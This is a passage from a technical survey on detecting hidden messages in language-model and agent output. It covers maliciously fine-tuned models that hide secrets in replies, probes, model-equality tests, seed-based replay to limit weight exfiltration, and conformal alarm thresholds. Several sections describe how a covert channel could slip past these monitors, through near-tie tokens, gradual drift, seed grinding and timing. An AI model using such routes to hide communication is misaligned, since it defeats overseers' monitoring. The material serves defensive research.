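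The proof itself has a gap. It defines two messages as having the same meaning if a short program can reconstruct each of them from the same string $D$, a description of that meaning. The first step of the proof then assumes the reverse, that a short program can recover $D$ from $M_2$. This doesn't follow, because $D$ may contain information that $M_2$ lacks, just as a book contains more than its first sentence.

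The definition is also too weak to capture meaning. The string $D$ could be the two messages joined end to end, so any two messages would count as having the same meaning. This makes the theorem false as stated. A supposed rewriting that discards the cover and outputs only the payload meets every condition in the definitions, but the complexity of the result is $K(\Pi)$, however complex the cover was.

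A natural repair is to require that a short program can recover the shared meaning $D$ from either message. Since $M_2$ then determines both the meaning and the payload, and the payload is independent of the meaning,

$$K(M_2) \ge K(D) + K(\Pi) - O(\log n)$$

The cover's complexity no longer appears in the result. An innocent message also contains information beyond its meaning, because the writer chose among many ways of expressing it. A sender can encode a payload in those choices, and this necessarily raises complexity above the normal level only if the payload needs more bits than ordinary wording would have used. That depends on how varied the sender's normal wording is, so the theorem can't remove the need for a baseline.

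### When the fine-tuning is malicious

An organisation that runs a public model on its own servers can use the original release as a surrogate for a copy that may have been tampered with. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) tested how much this helps. They fine-tuned Llama and Ministral models to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it in otherwise ordinary replies, then looked for signs of the fine-tuning.

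In most configurations, the replies were about as coherent as the original model's. Perplexity and KL divergence from the original rose more noticeably but stayed within the range that the researchers consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. Honest customisation can cause shifts of the same size, so a tester who finds one can conclude only that someone trained the model further, which the organisation may already know.

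Westphal and colleagues also argue from theory that these measures could stay low even with a large payload. In their worked example, a model hides 10 bits per token with an average KL divergence of only 0.026 nats. This figure is far too low because it assumes that whenever the message requires a token other than the model's first choice, that token is the second choice and has a probability of 0.3. Ten bits per token means 1,024 possible signals at each position, and most of them would require a much less likely token. If the required token had a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the example stayed roughly the same, their formula would give about 1.0 nat, roughly 40 times as much. Their experiments are better evidence that output tests fall short, but they covered only one hidden bit per token.

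The researchers had more success when they examined the model's internal activity with probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict a piece of information from that activity. For each language model, they put 1,000 different secrets into prompts, trained probes on 800 of the resulting runs and tested them on the other 200. At the final layer, probes usually predicted 95–100% of the hidden bits correctly in the tampered models, compared with about 60% in the originals.

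Unlike that test, a second kind of probe doesn't require the defender to know how the scheme turns a secret into bits. The researchers used it to predict a numerical representation of the secret and measured its success by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. For one Llama model, the similarity rose from 0.18 in the original to 0.51 after malicious training.

Both signals survived when ordinary instruction-following examples made up a quarter of the training data. Bit accuracy was at least 96% in 15 of 16 configurations, and the second probe did better on the tampered model than on the original in all 16. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the payload so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. Bit probes separated tampered models from originals in only three of eight cases. The second probe could usually still separate them, but not for the fully fine-tuned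 Ministral model.

These results are encouraging for a defender with access to the model's internals, but they don't remove the reference problem. Westphal and colleagues compared tampered models with the untouched originals, not with models fine-tuned for an honest purpose. A model trained to quote order numbers from its prompts might also keep them readable in its last layers. The defender would need probe results from harmless fine-tunes to know what level of readability is suspicious. The test prompts also presented the secrets in the format used in the malicious training, which a real defender would have to guess. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this kind of sender from outputs alone remains an open problem.

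### Checking the match

A tester who can query the suspect model can check the surrogate's accuracy with two tests that compare the models' outputs directly.

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs only completions from both models, with no access to weights or token probabilities. The tester gives both the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and counts how often two completions have the same token at the same position. If the models match, a completion from one should agree with a completion from the other about as often as two from the same model agree. For one prompt and completions of up to $L$ tokens, the underlying distance is

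$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_x \big(P_i(x) - Q_i(x)\big)^2$$

where $P_i(x)$ and $Q_i(x)$ are the probabilities that each model writes token $x$ at position $i$. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the completions between the two groups many times and recalculate. Because the formula treats each position separately, it can miss a change in how tokens combine if their frequencies at each position stay the same.

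In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt from each model, the test detected quantised or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a 5% false-positive rate. It detected completely different models 100% of the time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if it matched Meta's published weights at either of two common numerical precisions, which made the null hypothesis composite. The test still flagged 11 endpoints. One was about as far from the published weights as those weights were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

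The rank-based uniformity test, introduced earlier, requires the surrogate's token probabilities but only the text of the suspect model's replies. The surrogate is a local copy of the reference model. The tester sends 100 prompts to the suspect model, once each, and draws 100 replies to each prompt from the local copy. Every reply is scored by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the local copy's list of likely tokens. The tester then ranks each suspect reply's score among those of its 100 reference replies and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread.

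*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* compared the two methods using 100 replies from the suspect API for each. The researchers considered a provider that sends some requests to an altered model and the rest to the genuine one. The table gives the detection rate averaged over all shares of altered requests from 0 to 100%. A test that could not detect the change would score about 0.05.

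| Change to the model | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden system prompt, six cases | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests detected hidden system prompts well, 4-bit quantisation moderately well, and 8-bit quantisation hardly at all. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

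For agents, a tester might compare actions as well as words. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of two-sample test to an agent's choice of tools. It records how often the agent picks each option in a set of standard situations and measures the squared difference from a reference agent's frequencies. Tool choices fall into far fewer categories than free text, but comparing them can't show whether the surrogate predicts the wording of the agent's messages.

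### What the result leaves open

A mismatch means the surrogate's scores are unreliable, but it doesn't identify the cause. The rank test detected fine-tuning on both harmless and harmful instructions. Chauvin and colleagues say their log-probability method can't distinguish a new model from a change in hardware or software. A system prompt or sampling setting can also cause a mismatch, even when the weights are identical.

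A formatting difference can also cause a test to flag a model. When the rank-test researchers checked a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, Model Equality Testing flagged it every time and the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing's detection rate fell to 21%.

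Watermarks are an especially difficult case because they are hidden signals with an innocent purpose. Providers may subtly alter a model's token choices so that they can later recognise its output, and Model Equality Testing can detect this alteration. A tester whose surrogate lacks the watermark would find that all the provider's text departs from the baseline, and might mistake the watermark for a hidden message.

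Passing an equality test is also weak reassurance. Chauvin and colleagues tried Model Equality Testing on a benchmark that included very small changes to five open models, and it had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.915 for their log-probability method. A surrogate could therefore pass and still have an error larger than a subtle hidden signal. In the earlier example of a subtle scheme, the squared distance between innocent and stego text is about 0.002 per position, while that between innocent text and the mistaken baseline is about 0.014. The surrogate would still pass an equality test too small to detect that baseline error, and the likelihood ratio would then favour the wrong answer.

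The results also apply only to the prompts the tester chose and the time of the test. The model may match the surrogate on Wikipedia passages but not on bid negotiations. A dishonest provider might recognise the test queries and send them to a genuine copy, although the rank test makes this harder by using ordinary user prompts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many outputs are consistent with the same distribution, so a match can't rule out a scheme that hides text without changing the distribution.

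Both tests need more than an intercepted message. On the procurement platform, the operator would need permission to query each supplier's agent and, for the rank test, a trusted copy of the agent's model. The company running an agent's model already has the weights, so it can replay a logged message through them without a substitute.

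## Can an operator rebuild the baseline by replaying the model?

A company that runs its own model and keeps the right records can score a message, even months later, using the same weights, context and settings that produced it. This removes most of the errors that make an outside tester's attempt fail. How much the replay reveals about hidden text depends on whether the records include the random seed, the number from which the sampling software derives its random choices.

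### What to record

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and their numerical precision | The tester has to score with a surrogate |
| Code version and hardware | Rounding, truncation order and random draws may differ |
| Full context, including tool results | Copied names, figures and identifiers look surprising |
| Sampling settings for each request | Innocent text can look too varied or too predictable |
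| Output tokens, including hidden reasoning | Choices the model made while reasoning look random |
| Random seed | The tester knows how likely each token was, but not which one the sampler should have drawn |

This list largely follows the logging plan in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026), the paper on stolen weights discussed earlier. The paper has also appeared with "Detect" in its title. Under the plan, the server that passes messages between users and the model logs every input and output, along with the seed and a reference to the exact model release and code version.

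The log should hold tokens as well as text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. It should also include the template that the software wraps around a conversation. When Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, two of them diverged from the reference partly because they used an older template with an older system prompt.

Small details of the code can matter just as much. Ollama, a program for running models locally, may draw no random number when top-p leaves only one candidate token. If the replay program draws one anyway, its random numbers will be out of step with the original run for the rest of the reply.

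Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. To replay this process, the tester needs the draft model and a record of whether each token was accepted, replaced or added at the end. Both teams sketched how such a replay could work, but neither tested it.

### Replay in one pass

If an operator generates the reply again and compares the two versions, a mismatch isn't enough to show hidden text, because a single different token changes the context for everything after it. If the logged reply begins "the cat sat on" and the new one begins "the cat sat beside", the rest will differ even if the logged reply contains no hidden text.

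Replay avoids this by giving the model the logged context and reply together. At each position, the model computes next-token probabilities from the preceding logged tokens. The tester scores the logged token, then keeps it in the context for the next position, even if the model would have chosen another.

Replay is also faster than generation. When generating, a model must finish each token before starting the next, and each step loads the model's working data from memory again. During replay every token is already known, so the hardware can process all positions in parallel. This is called prefill, and it is how a model normally reads a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of generation.

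The saving is smaller for agents that read a lot and write little. If an agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 100, nearly all the original work was prefill, so replaying the call takes almost as much computation as making it. Even then, an operator that replays 1% of calls adds only about 1% to its computing bill.

### What replay shows without the seed

If an operator replays the model with the sender's weights, context and settings, the scoring distribution $Q$ equals the sender's innocent distribution $P$, apart from small numerical errors. This removes the offset and the false alarms from copied identifiers and unseen reasoning. The operator can then detect any scheme that changes the sender's probabilities, given enough text.

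A scheme that leaves those probabilities unchanged still passes. Rinberg and colleagues restate a more general result, a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. It says that if standard cryptography works, then for any detector that runs in reasonable time and looks only at the text, some hiding scheme will trigger the detector barely more often than innocent text does. That scheme can carry almost as many bits as the surprisal of the sender's most probable text.

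Even predictable text can hide enough data to be useful to an intruder. In Karvonen and colleagues' reference set-up, replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 0.27 nats (0.39 bits) per token. A server that hid data without changing the model's probabilities could therefore fit up to about 195 bits into a 500-token reply, which is more than the random part of a booking identifier.

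Recording the model's internal activity doesn't solve this. Karvonen and colleagues tested compressed fingerprints of that activity and could recognise a model with 4-bit weights from two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the model processed a text, not that its sampler chose it. An intruder could write any reply, run it through the genuine model and log a perfect fingerprint.

### How the seed picks a token

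A computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed calculation that starts from a seed, so anyone with the same seed and code can reproduce them. Once the tester knows the random numbers, there is normally only one token that the sampler should have returned.

Many servers choose that token by Gumbel-max sampling. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the software derives a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 from the seed and converts it into an offset:

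$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

It multiplies the offset by the temperature $T$, adds the result to the token's logit $z_i$, and returns the token with the highest total. The winner is the prescribed token:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1. The logits below are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, and the offsets are what one seed might produce.

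| Token | Probability | Logit | Offset | Total | Distance behind the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.09 | −0.60 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.03 | −0.17 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.23 | −1.38 | 1.21 |

A is the most likely token under the model, but this seed selects B. Over many seeds, B wins 30% of the time, which matches its probability. To see why, let $E_i = -\ln u_i$. A token's total is then $\ln(p_i/E_i)$, so the winner is the token with the smallest $E_i/p_i$. Each ratio behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random, on average $p_i$ times an hour. Token $i$'s bus comes first with probability $p_i$, because that is its share of all the buses.

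If the log shows that the server returned A, the tester knows something interfered, even though A was the model's most likely output. A likelihood test without the seed would not have flagged it.

The last column of the table is the Token-DiFR margin, the score that Karvonen and colleagues introduced. For a returned token $t^*$ it is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

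A margin of zero means the server returned the prescribed token. If truncation should have removed the returned token, the margin is infinite, so the researchers cap it before averaging.

Other software lays the token probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a single random number, and returns the token whose interval contains it. The tester can check this method too, by measuring how far the random number lies from the returned token's interval.

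Having to match the seed leaves a compromised server very little room to hide information. At the position in the table, a server that only had to match the probabilities could convey up to 1.49 bits, the entropy of the three choices, but one that must match the seed has to return B and conveys nothing. It can hide information only if an honest server would sometimes return a different token even with the same seed.

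### Numerical noise

Honest servers sometimes return different tokens because computers round the result of each arithmetic operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A language model performs an enormous number of additions, and changing their order slightly alters the logits.

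The order changes with the number of users' requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the service is. It also changes with the type of processor, the software version, and whether the model is split across several processors. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, are especially sensitive because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

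The effect appears even at a temperature of zero, where nothing is drawn at random. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. In a similar test of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a fixed seed, Rinberg and colleagues found that about 95% of the points in its replies had only one continuation, and most of the rest had two. On their own server, where they controlled the load, Llama 3.1 8B had only one continuation at 99.8% of points.

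Numerical noise usually changes the chosen token only when two totals are almost equal. B leads by 0.43 in the example, so an error of 0.01 in the logits wouldn't matter. At another position, A might lead B by only 0.005, and the same error could reverse their order. The tester has to accept either token there, so an intruder can hide up to one bit by choosing between them.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured how often this happens on four open models. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of innocent tokens differed from the prescribed one, but 41% to 87% of innocent replies contained at least one mismatch, so an operator can't flag a reply for a single wrong token. The margin between the top two totals is far more informative than the presence of a mismatch. Roughly 10–40% of innocent tokens mismatched where the totals were closest, compared with less than 0.1% where they were furthest apart.

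An operator could instead remove most of the noise. If verification runs on the same type of processor, with software that always adds numbers in the same order, replay should reproduce the text exactly and any mismatch would be suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this will suit most services, which mix several types of hardware and software.

### Detecting a changed model

The main test of Token-DiFR, published in November 2025, used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, Karvonen and colleagues collected roughly a million output tokens from each of nine configurations. Some configurations ran the model correctly but on different hardware or software, and others contained a deliberate fault. The researchers then replayed all the outputs on one reference system.

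In their summary, over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs and the replay. For the two smaller models, the rate was about 99% in every honest set-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B was less consistent. Its rate was 99.9% when the replay used the same hardware and software as the original run, 97% when the original run used an older type of processor, and 95% when it used different serving software.

These rates need to be compared with the match rate for the wrong seed, which was still 76–85% because most tokens in a chat reply have one overwhelmingly likely candidate. The seed matters only at the remaining positions, which are also where a server has room to hide something.

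The next table gives the AUC of the average margin for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The baseline combines honest text from two types of processor.

| Tokens examined | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

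The method recognised the 4-bit model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also worked under the temperature adjustment that had caused detectors based on cross-entropy to fail.

The temperature change was much harder to find. At false-positive rates below 1%, the test did no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens, because a slightly higher temperature mostly reverses near-ties, as numerical noise does. At the wrong temperature, only one token in a thousand had a finite margin above 0.21. For honest text from the older processor, the same cutoff was 4.02, so the harmless change of hardware produced much larger margins than the wrong temperature did.

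Ordinary cross-entropy detected this change, because a higher temperature directly raises average surprisal. The margin test could also detect it within a few thousand tokens when the replay used the same hardware and software as the server. An operator should therefore record which hardware produced each reply and compare the reply with honest text from the same set-up.

None of these faults carried a hidden message. The one most like a subtle intruder was a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random between its top two candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, the average margin did not detect this bug, but a score that counted only the most extreme margins separated buggy from honest text perfectly at 10,000 tokens. An operator can compute both scores from the same replay, and probably should, because it can't know in advance whether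 an intruder will make many small changes or a few large ones.

### Limiting what a compromised server can leak

Nobody can test every scheme an intruder might use, so Rinberg and colleagues try to limit all of them at once by framing the problem as a game. The intruder controls a server and has to pass a random string of $n$ bits to an accomplice outside. The server receives the string and the seed and writes a reply. A warden who also has the seed then decides whether to flag the reply. The intruder wins if the warden lets it through and the accomplice recovers every bit. A good warden rarely flags honest replies and keeps the intruder's chance of winning close to $2^{-n}$, the chance of guessing the string.

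The warden relies on the fixed-seed likelihood of each token, which is the probability that an honest server with that seed would have returned it, allowing for numerical noise. To estimate this from the margin, the warden must assume a noise level. In the three-token example, A has about a 0.1% chance of overtaking B if the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 38%, and the seed hardly constrains the server.

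Let $A_t(\tau)$ be the set of tokens at position $t$ whose fixed-seed likelihood is at least some threshold $\tau$, and $|A_t(\tau)|$ the number of tokens in it. A server that returns only accepted tokens can convey at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t(\tau)| \text{ bits.}$$

A position with one acceptable token adds nothing to the sum, and a position with two adds one bit. The limit doesn't depend on how the intruder encodes the data.

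Rinberg and colleagues also prove three general bounds. The broadest one applies even if the accomplice knows the seed. If the warden accepts only replies whose average surprisal, given the seed, is at most $r$ bits per token, then each accepted reply of $\ell$ tokens has probability at least $2^{-\ell r}$. Since probabilities can't add up to more than one, there are at most $2^{\ell r}$ such replies, and choosing among them conveys at most $r$ bits per token. The accompanying guarantee about false alarms is too weak to use because it limits the false-positive rate only when $r$ exceeds the most bits that any token could carry, so an operator has to measure that rate on real traffic.

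The other two bounds assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In a simplified model, 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. If the server has too little time to search for replies with unusually many ambiguous positions, it can leak only slightly more than 0.02 bits per token.

Under a stricter arrangement, the server must commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next. This should reduce the leak further, but the published formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same 2%. The figure is high because the formula treats the channel as one that delivers the wrong bit 98% of the time, which an accomplice could read by reversing every bit. If a forced token instead agrees with the intended bit half the time, the error rate is 49%, and the standard capacity formula gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

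### What the measured limit means

To estimate values for the first formula, Rinberg and colleagues generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 real chat prompts on four open models. Their likelihood estimates were imperfect and gave about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B the worst possible score. They therefore added a check on how highly the model ranked each token. They call a low-likelihood token "suspicious" if it is still among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. With a rank cutoff of 8, a suspicious token can convey at most 3 bits.

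For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this kept extractable information below 0.5%, which the researchers describe as a more than 200-fold slowdown for a thief. A server that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days to leak a one-terabyte model, instead of about one. The protection weakened only slightly when prompts grew to 12,000 tokens.

The percentage appears to be a share of the most that any token could carry, about 16 bits, so the limit is roughly 0.08 bits per token. Even without the seed, a replay test would limit a server to the entropy of its text, about 0.39 bits per token for this model, so using the seed slows the leak about fivefold. The real improvement may be larger, because 0.08 is an upper bound that no intruder is known to reach.

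Like the perplexity filter, this limit does little to protect small secrets. At 0.08 bits per token, a compromised server could leak a five-digit bid price in about 210 tokens.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives $10^{-2}$, or 1%, and the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$%, or one token in 10,000. The second is right. The paper's charts measure false positives as a percentage of tokens, and a later experiment by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues supports that reading. They applied the rule to streams of 250 innocent replies from a small Llama model, about 52,000 tokens per stream, and 98.4% of the streams contained at least one dangerous token. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, each stream should contain about five on average, and a few streams should contain none. At 1%, each stream would contain more than 500, and no stream would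 be free of them.

The rate counts only tokens classed as dangerous. In the main results, up to another 0.5% of honest tokens may be classed as suspicious. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, a 500-token reply has about a 5% chance of containing one.

The limit comes from ordinary prompts, but an accomplice may be able to choose the prompts. A later paper, *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), reports that carefully chosen prompts can double the leak and reduce the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold.

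Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the rule against two kinds of simulated intruder. One didn't know the seed and leaked 0.10–0.18 bits per token. This intruder returned many wrong tokens, but the rule never raised an alarm over them. With the noise scale and threshold used in this test, the rule accepts any token whose total is within about 3.5 of the winner's, which would include all three in the earlier example. It labelled the intruder's tokens outside that range only as suspicious, because they were among the model's most likely tokens. The rule's false alarms came from honest positions where the seed had prescribed an unlikely token and numerical noise changed the result.

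The other intruder knew the seed and deviated only at near-ties, where honest servers also produce most of their mismatches. Even a test that pooled evidence over 250 replies missed some of these leaks, including one on Qwen3-30B-A3B of 0.03 bits per token, or about 2,100 bits in total. That is too little to steal a model but enough to leak several encryption keys. The simulated accomplice also needed the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't release. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that an intruder could leak data without them at a lower rate.

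### What the operator has to trust

All of these limits hold only if the log is accurate. If an intruder can send a reply without logging it, or log an innocent reply and send a different one, replay won't detect the missing entry or the switch. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of every record and keeping copies on several independent systems, so that nobody can alter the log unnoticed. They also want the network to block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a logged request.

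The replay has to run on a machine that the intruder doesn't control. This is easier than securing the main servers, because the verification machine can be slow and its code simple. The machine holds a copy of the weights, so it could give an intruder another place to steal them from, but it needs to send out little more than a verdict.

An operator can replay a random sample of messages instead of all of them, provided the intruder can't predict or influence which ones are chosen. If 1% of messages are malicious, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The sample has to be larger if the test needs more evidence than one message supplies. For a 99% chance of including at least 100 malicious messages, the operator needs a sample of about 12,500.

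The seeds also have to come from a source that the intruder can't influence. If a compromised server could try 1,024 seeds and choose which reply to send, every token would still match the recorded seed, but the choice of reply could convey up to 10 bits. Fixed retry limits and seeds generated on a separate, trusted machine prevent this.

The two uses of replay conflict over who should set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set it, so that customers can check which model they are getting. Rinberg and colleagues advise against this, because a customer working with the intruder would then know exactly where the near-ties are. A company could perhaps offer customer-chosen seeds only on a separate service for audits.

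Replay also checks only the tokens. A server could, for example, send information through the timing of its replies, and the log would show nothing unusual.

Finally, replay doesn't check the context or the weights. If a compromised tool returned a false booking number and the agent copied it, every token would match the replay. The tokens would also match if the deployed model hid text by itself.

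### Where replay isn't possible

A single missing tool result can make replay fail. If the log doesn't contain the booking tool's result, the model can't predict the identifier, and the replay will produce different digits at almost every position. Calling the tool again doesn't help, because it will return a new identifier. The operator can still check the parts of the message that don't depend on the missing result, but it can't tell whether the identifier is genuine unless the booking company kept its own record. The same problem arises with web pages that have since changed and private files that the operator had to delete.

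Replay is harder when the agent belongs to someone else, as on the procurement platform. If a supplier's agent runs on a published model, the platform could download the weights, but it would still lack the private cost sheet behind each bid. The platform wouldn't need a seed if the agent ran at a temperature of zero, but a supplier might use that setting only when it expected an audit.

Each supplier, or the company hosting its model, could replay its own logs and report the result. That would help if an intruder had compromised a server without the supplier's knowledge. It would help much less if the supplier were part of the price-fixing, because the supplier would control the log, the context and perhaps the seed. The platform's records contain only the bids and messages the agents have sent.

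## Can past traffic set the alarm threshold instead?

The procurement platform can't replay its suppliers' agents, but it has an archive of the messages they sent. A tester in this position could use the archive to measure how surprising innocent text has been, instead of calculating how surprising it should be. Even a poor surrogate can do the scoring, because the tester compares new scores only with old ones.

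### Conformal calibration

Statisticians call the usual method conformal calibration. The tester scores a set of messages known to be innocent, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses one near the top as the alarm threshold. For $n$ calibration scores and a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the threshold's position in the list as

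$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

With 999 scores and a 1% target, $k$ is 990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The tester flags any new message that scores higher.

If a new innocent message comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the false-alarm rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any scoring model, and ties can only lower the rate.

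The argument requires the old and new messages to be exchangeable, meaning that the same messages would be equally probable in any order. Messages drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition.

Calibration compensates for a constant error in the reference. In an earlier example, innocent text averaged 1.60 bits per token but the tester expected 1.75, so stego text averaging 1.75 went unnoticed. A tester who calibrated on innocent 400-token texts would set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate near 1.69 bits and catch about 92% of those stego texts, even while scoring with the wrong reference. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies the same rule to detectors of machine-written text, calibrating on human-written texts.

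### What the guarantee leaves out

The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets a tester might have collected. A real tester has only one, so their actual rate depends on where its tenth-highest score happens to fall. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of that rate, which here is Beta(10, 990). About 90% of testers would get a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and about 7% would get one above 1.5%.

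A tester who wants more assurance can use the fifth-highest score, which leaves less than a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. Stricter targets need much more data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) calculates that certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 innocent cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% rate and about 3 million for one in a million.

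Those cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent innocent cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate. False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each message has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of innocent ten-message tasks will trigger at least one. A tester can avoid this by calibrating on the highest score from each task.

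Calibration doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. A score chosen at random would meet the 1% target and catch 1% of stego texts. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a less extreme case in DonkeyRail, a public filter meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents. It flags replies that closely resemble the documents an agent retrieved. The filter caught 11 of 19 replies that passed on a working instruction at its default threshold, but only one after it was calibrated on innocent replies.

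The overall alarm rate can also be acceptable when the rate for one kind of prompt is very high. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged none of one model's 48 routine acknowledgments but 37 of its 48 replies to users who had asked for a quotation. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee an exact error rate for every individual case without assumptions about the distribution.

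### When new traffic differs from old

Xiao calibrated the filter separately for two models, using 192 innocent replies from each. The resulting thresholds raised no alarms on those replies. On 192 new innocent replies from each model, they raised 15 false alarms (8%) for one model and 69 (36%) for the other. The new replies covered the same four kinds of task, but the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents had changed.

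Gao found a similar failure in monitors that predict whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool result. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20% on new cases. For one of these monitors, Gao calculated that a rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the old and new cases had the same distribution.

Neither experiment involved hidden text, but the ranking argument applies to any score. Likelihood scores may be especially vulnerable because unseen context can add a lot of surprisal.

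*ConformalGuard* (2026) shows that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between old and new innocent traffic. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If 5% of today's messages come from a new booking tool whose random identifiers always push the score over the threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 6%.

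If the mix of familiar tasks has changed, the tester can give more weight to old messages that resemble the new ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the remaining error is at most a weighted sum of the distances between old and new data. Reweighting can't help with a tool that never appeared in the archive. A model update also changes the scores. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends recalibrating after an update, but the procurement platform may not know when a supplier has changed its model.

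Some monitors recalibrate continuously, raising the threshold after each alarm and lowering it slightly after each message that passes. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves that this keeps the long-run alarm rate on target but limits how much evidence any lasting change can produce. If scores rise by $\delta$ and stay there, the monitor produces about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms in total, where $\eta$ controls the size of the threshold adjustments.

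Suppose hidden text adds 0.10 bits per token to an agent's average surprisal and $\eta$ is 0.01 bits. The monitor raises about ten extra alarms and then treats the higher level as normal, however long the hidden messages continue. If the rise is gradual, those ten alarms may be spread over months. Other update rules can't avoid this problem, because a monitor that has to tolerate innocent drift up to a certain speed can't reliably detect hidden text that shifts the scores in the same way.

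### Archives that already contain hidden text

The calibration messages are supposed to be innocent, but a tester who needs a detector for hidden text may have no way to check. Suppose 20 of the 999 messages carry hidden text and score above all the innocent ones. The tenth-highest score, which is the threshold, then belongs to one of these 20. By the same ranking argument, a new message from the same scheme has a 10 in 21 chance of exceeding it, so the test catches about 48% of such messages instead of all of them, as it would with a clean archive.

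If 100 of the calibration messages carry hidden text, the detection rate falls to about 10%. If a sender has hidden text in every message since the archive began, and the tester calibrates on that sender's messages alone, the rate is 1%.

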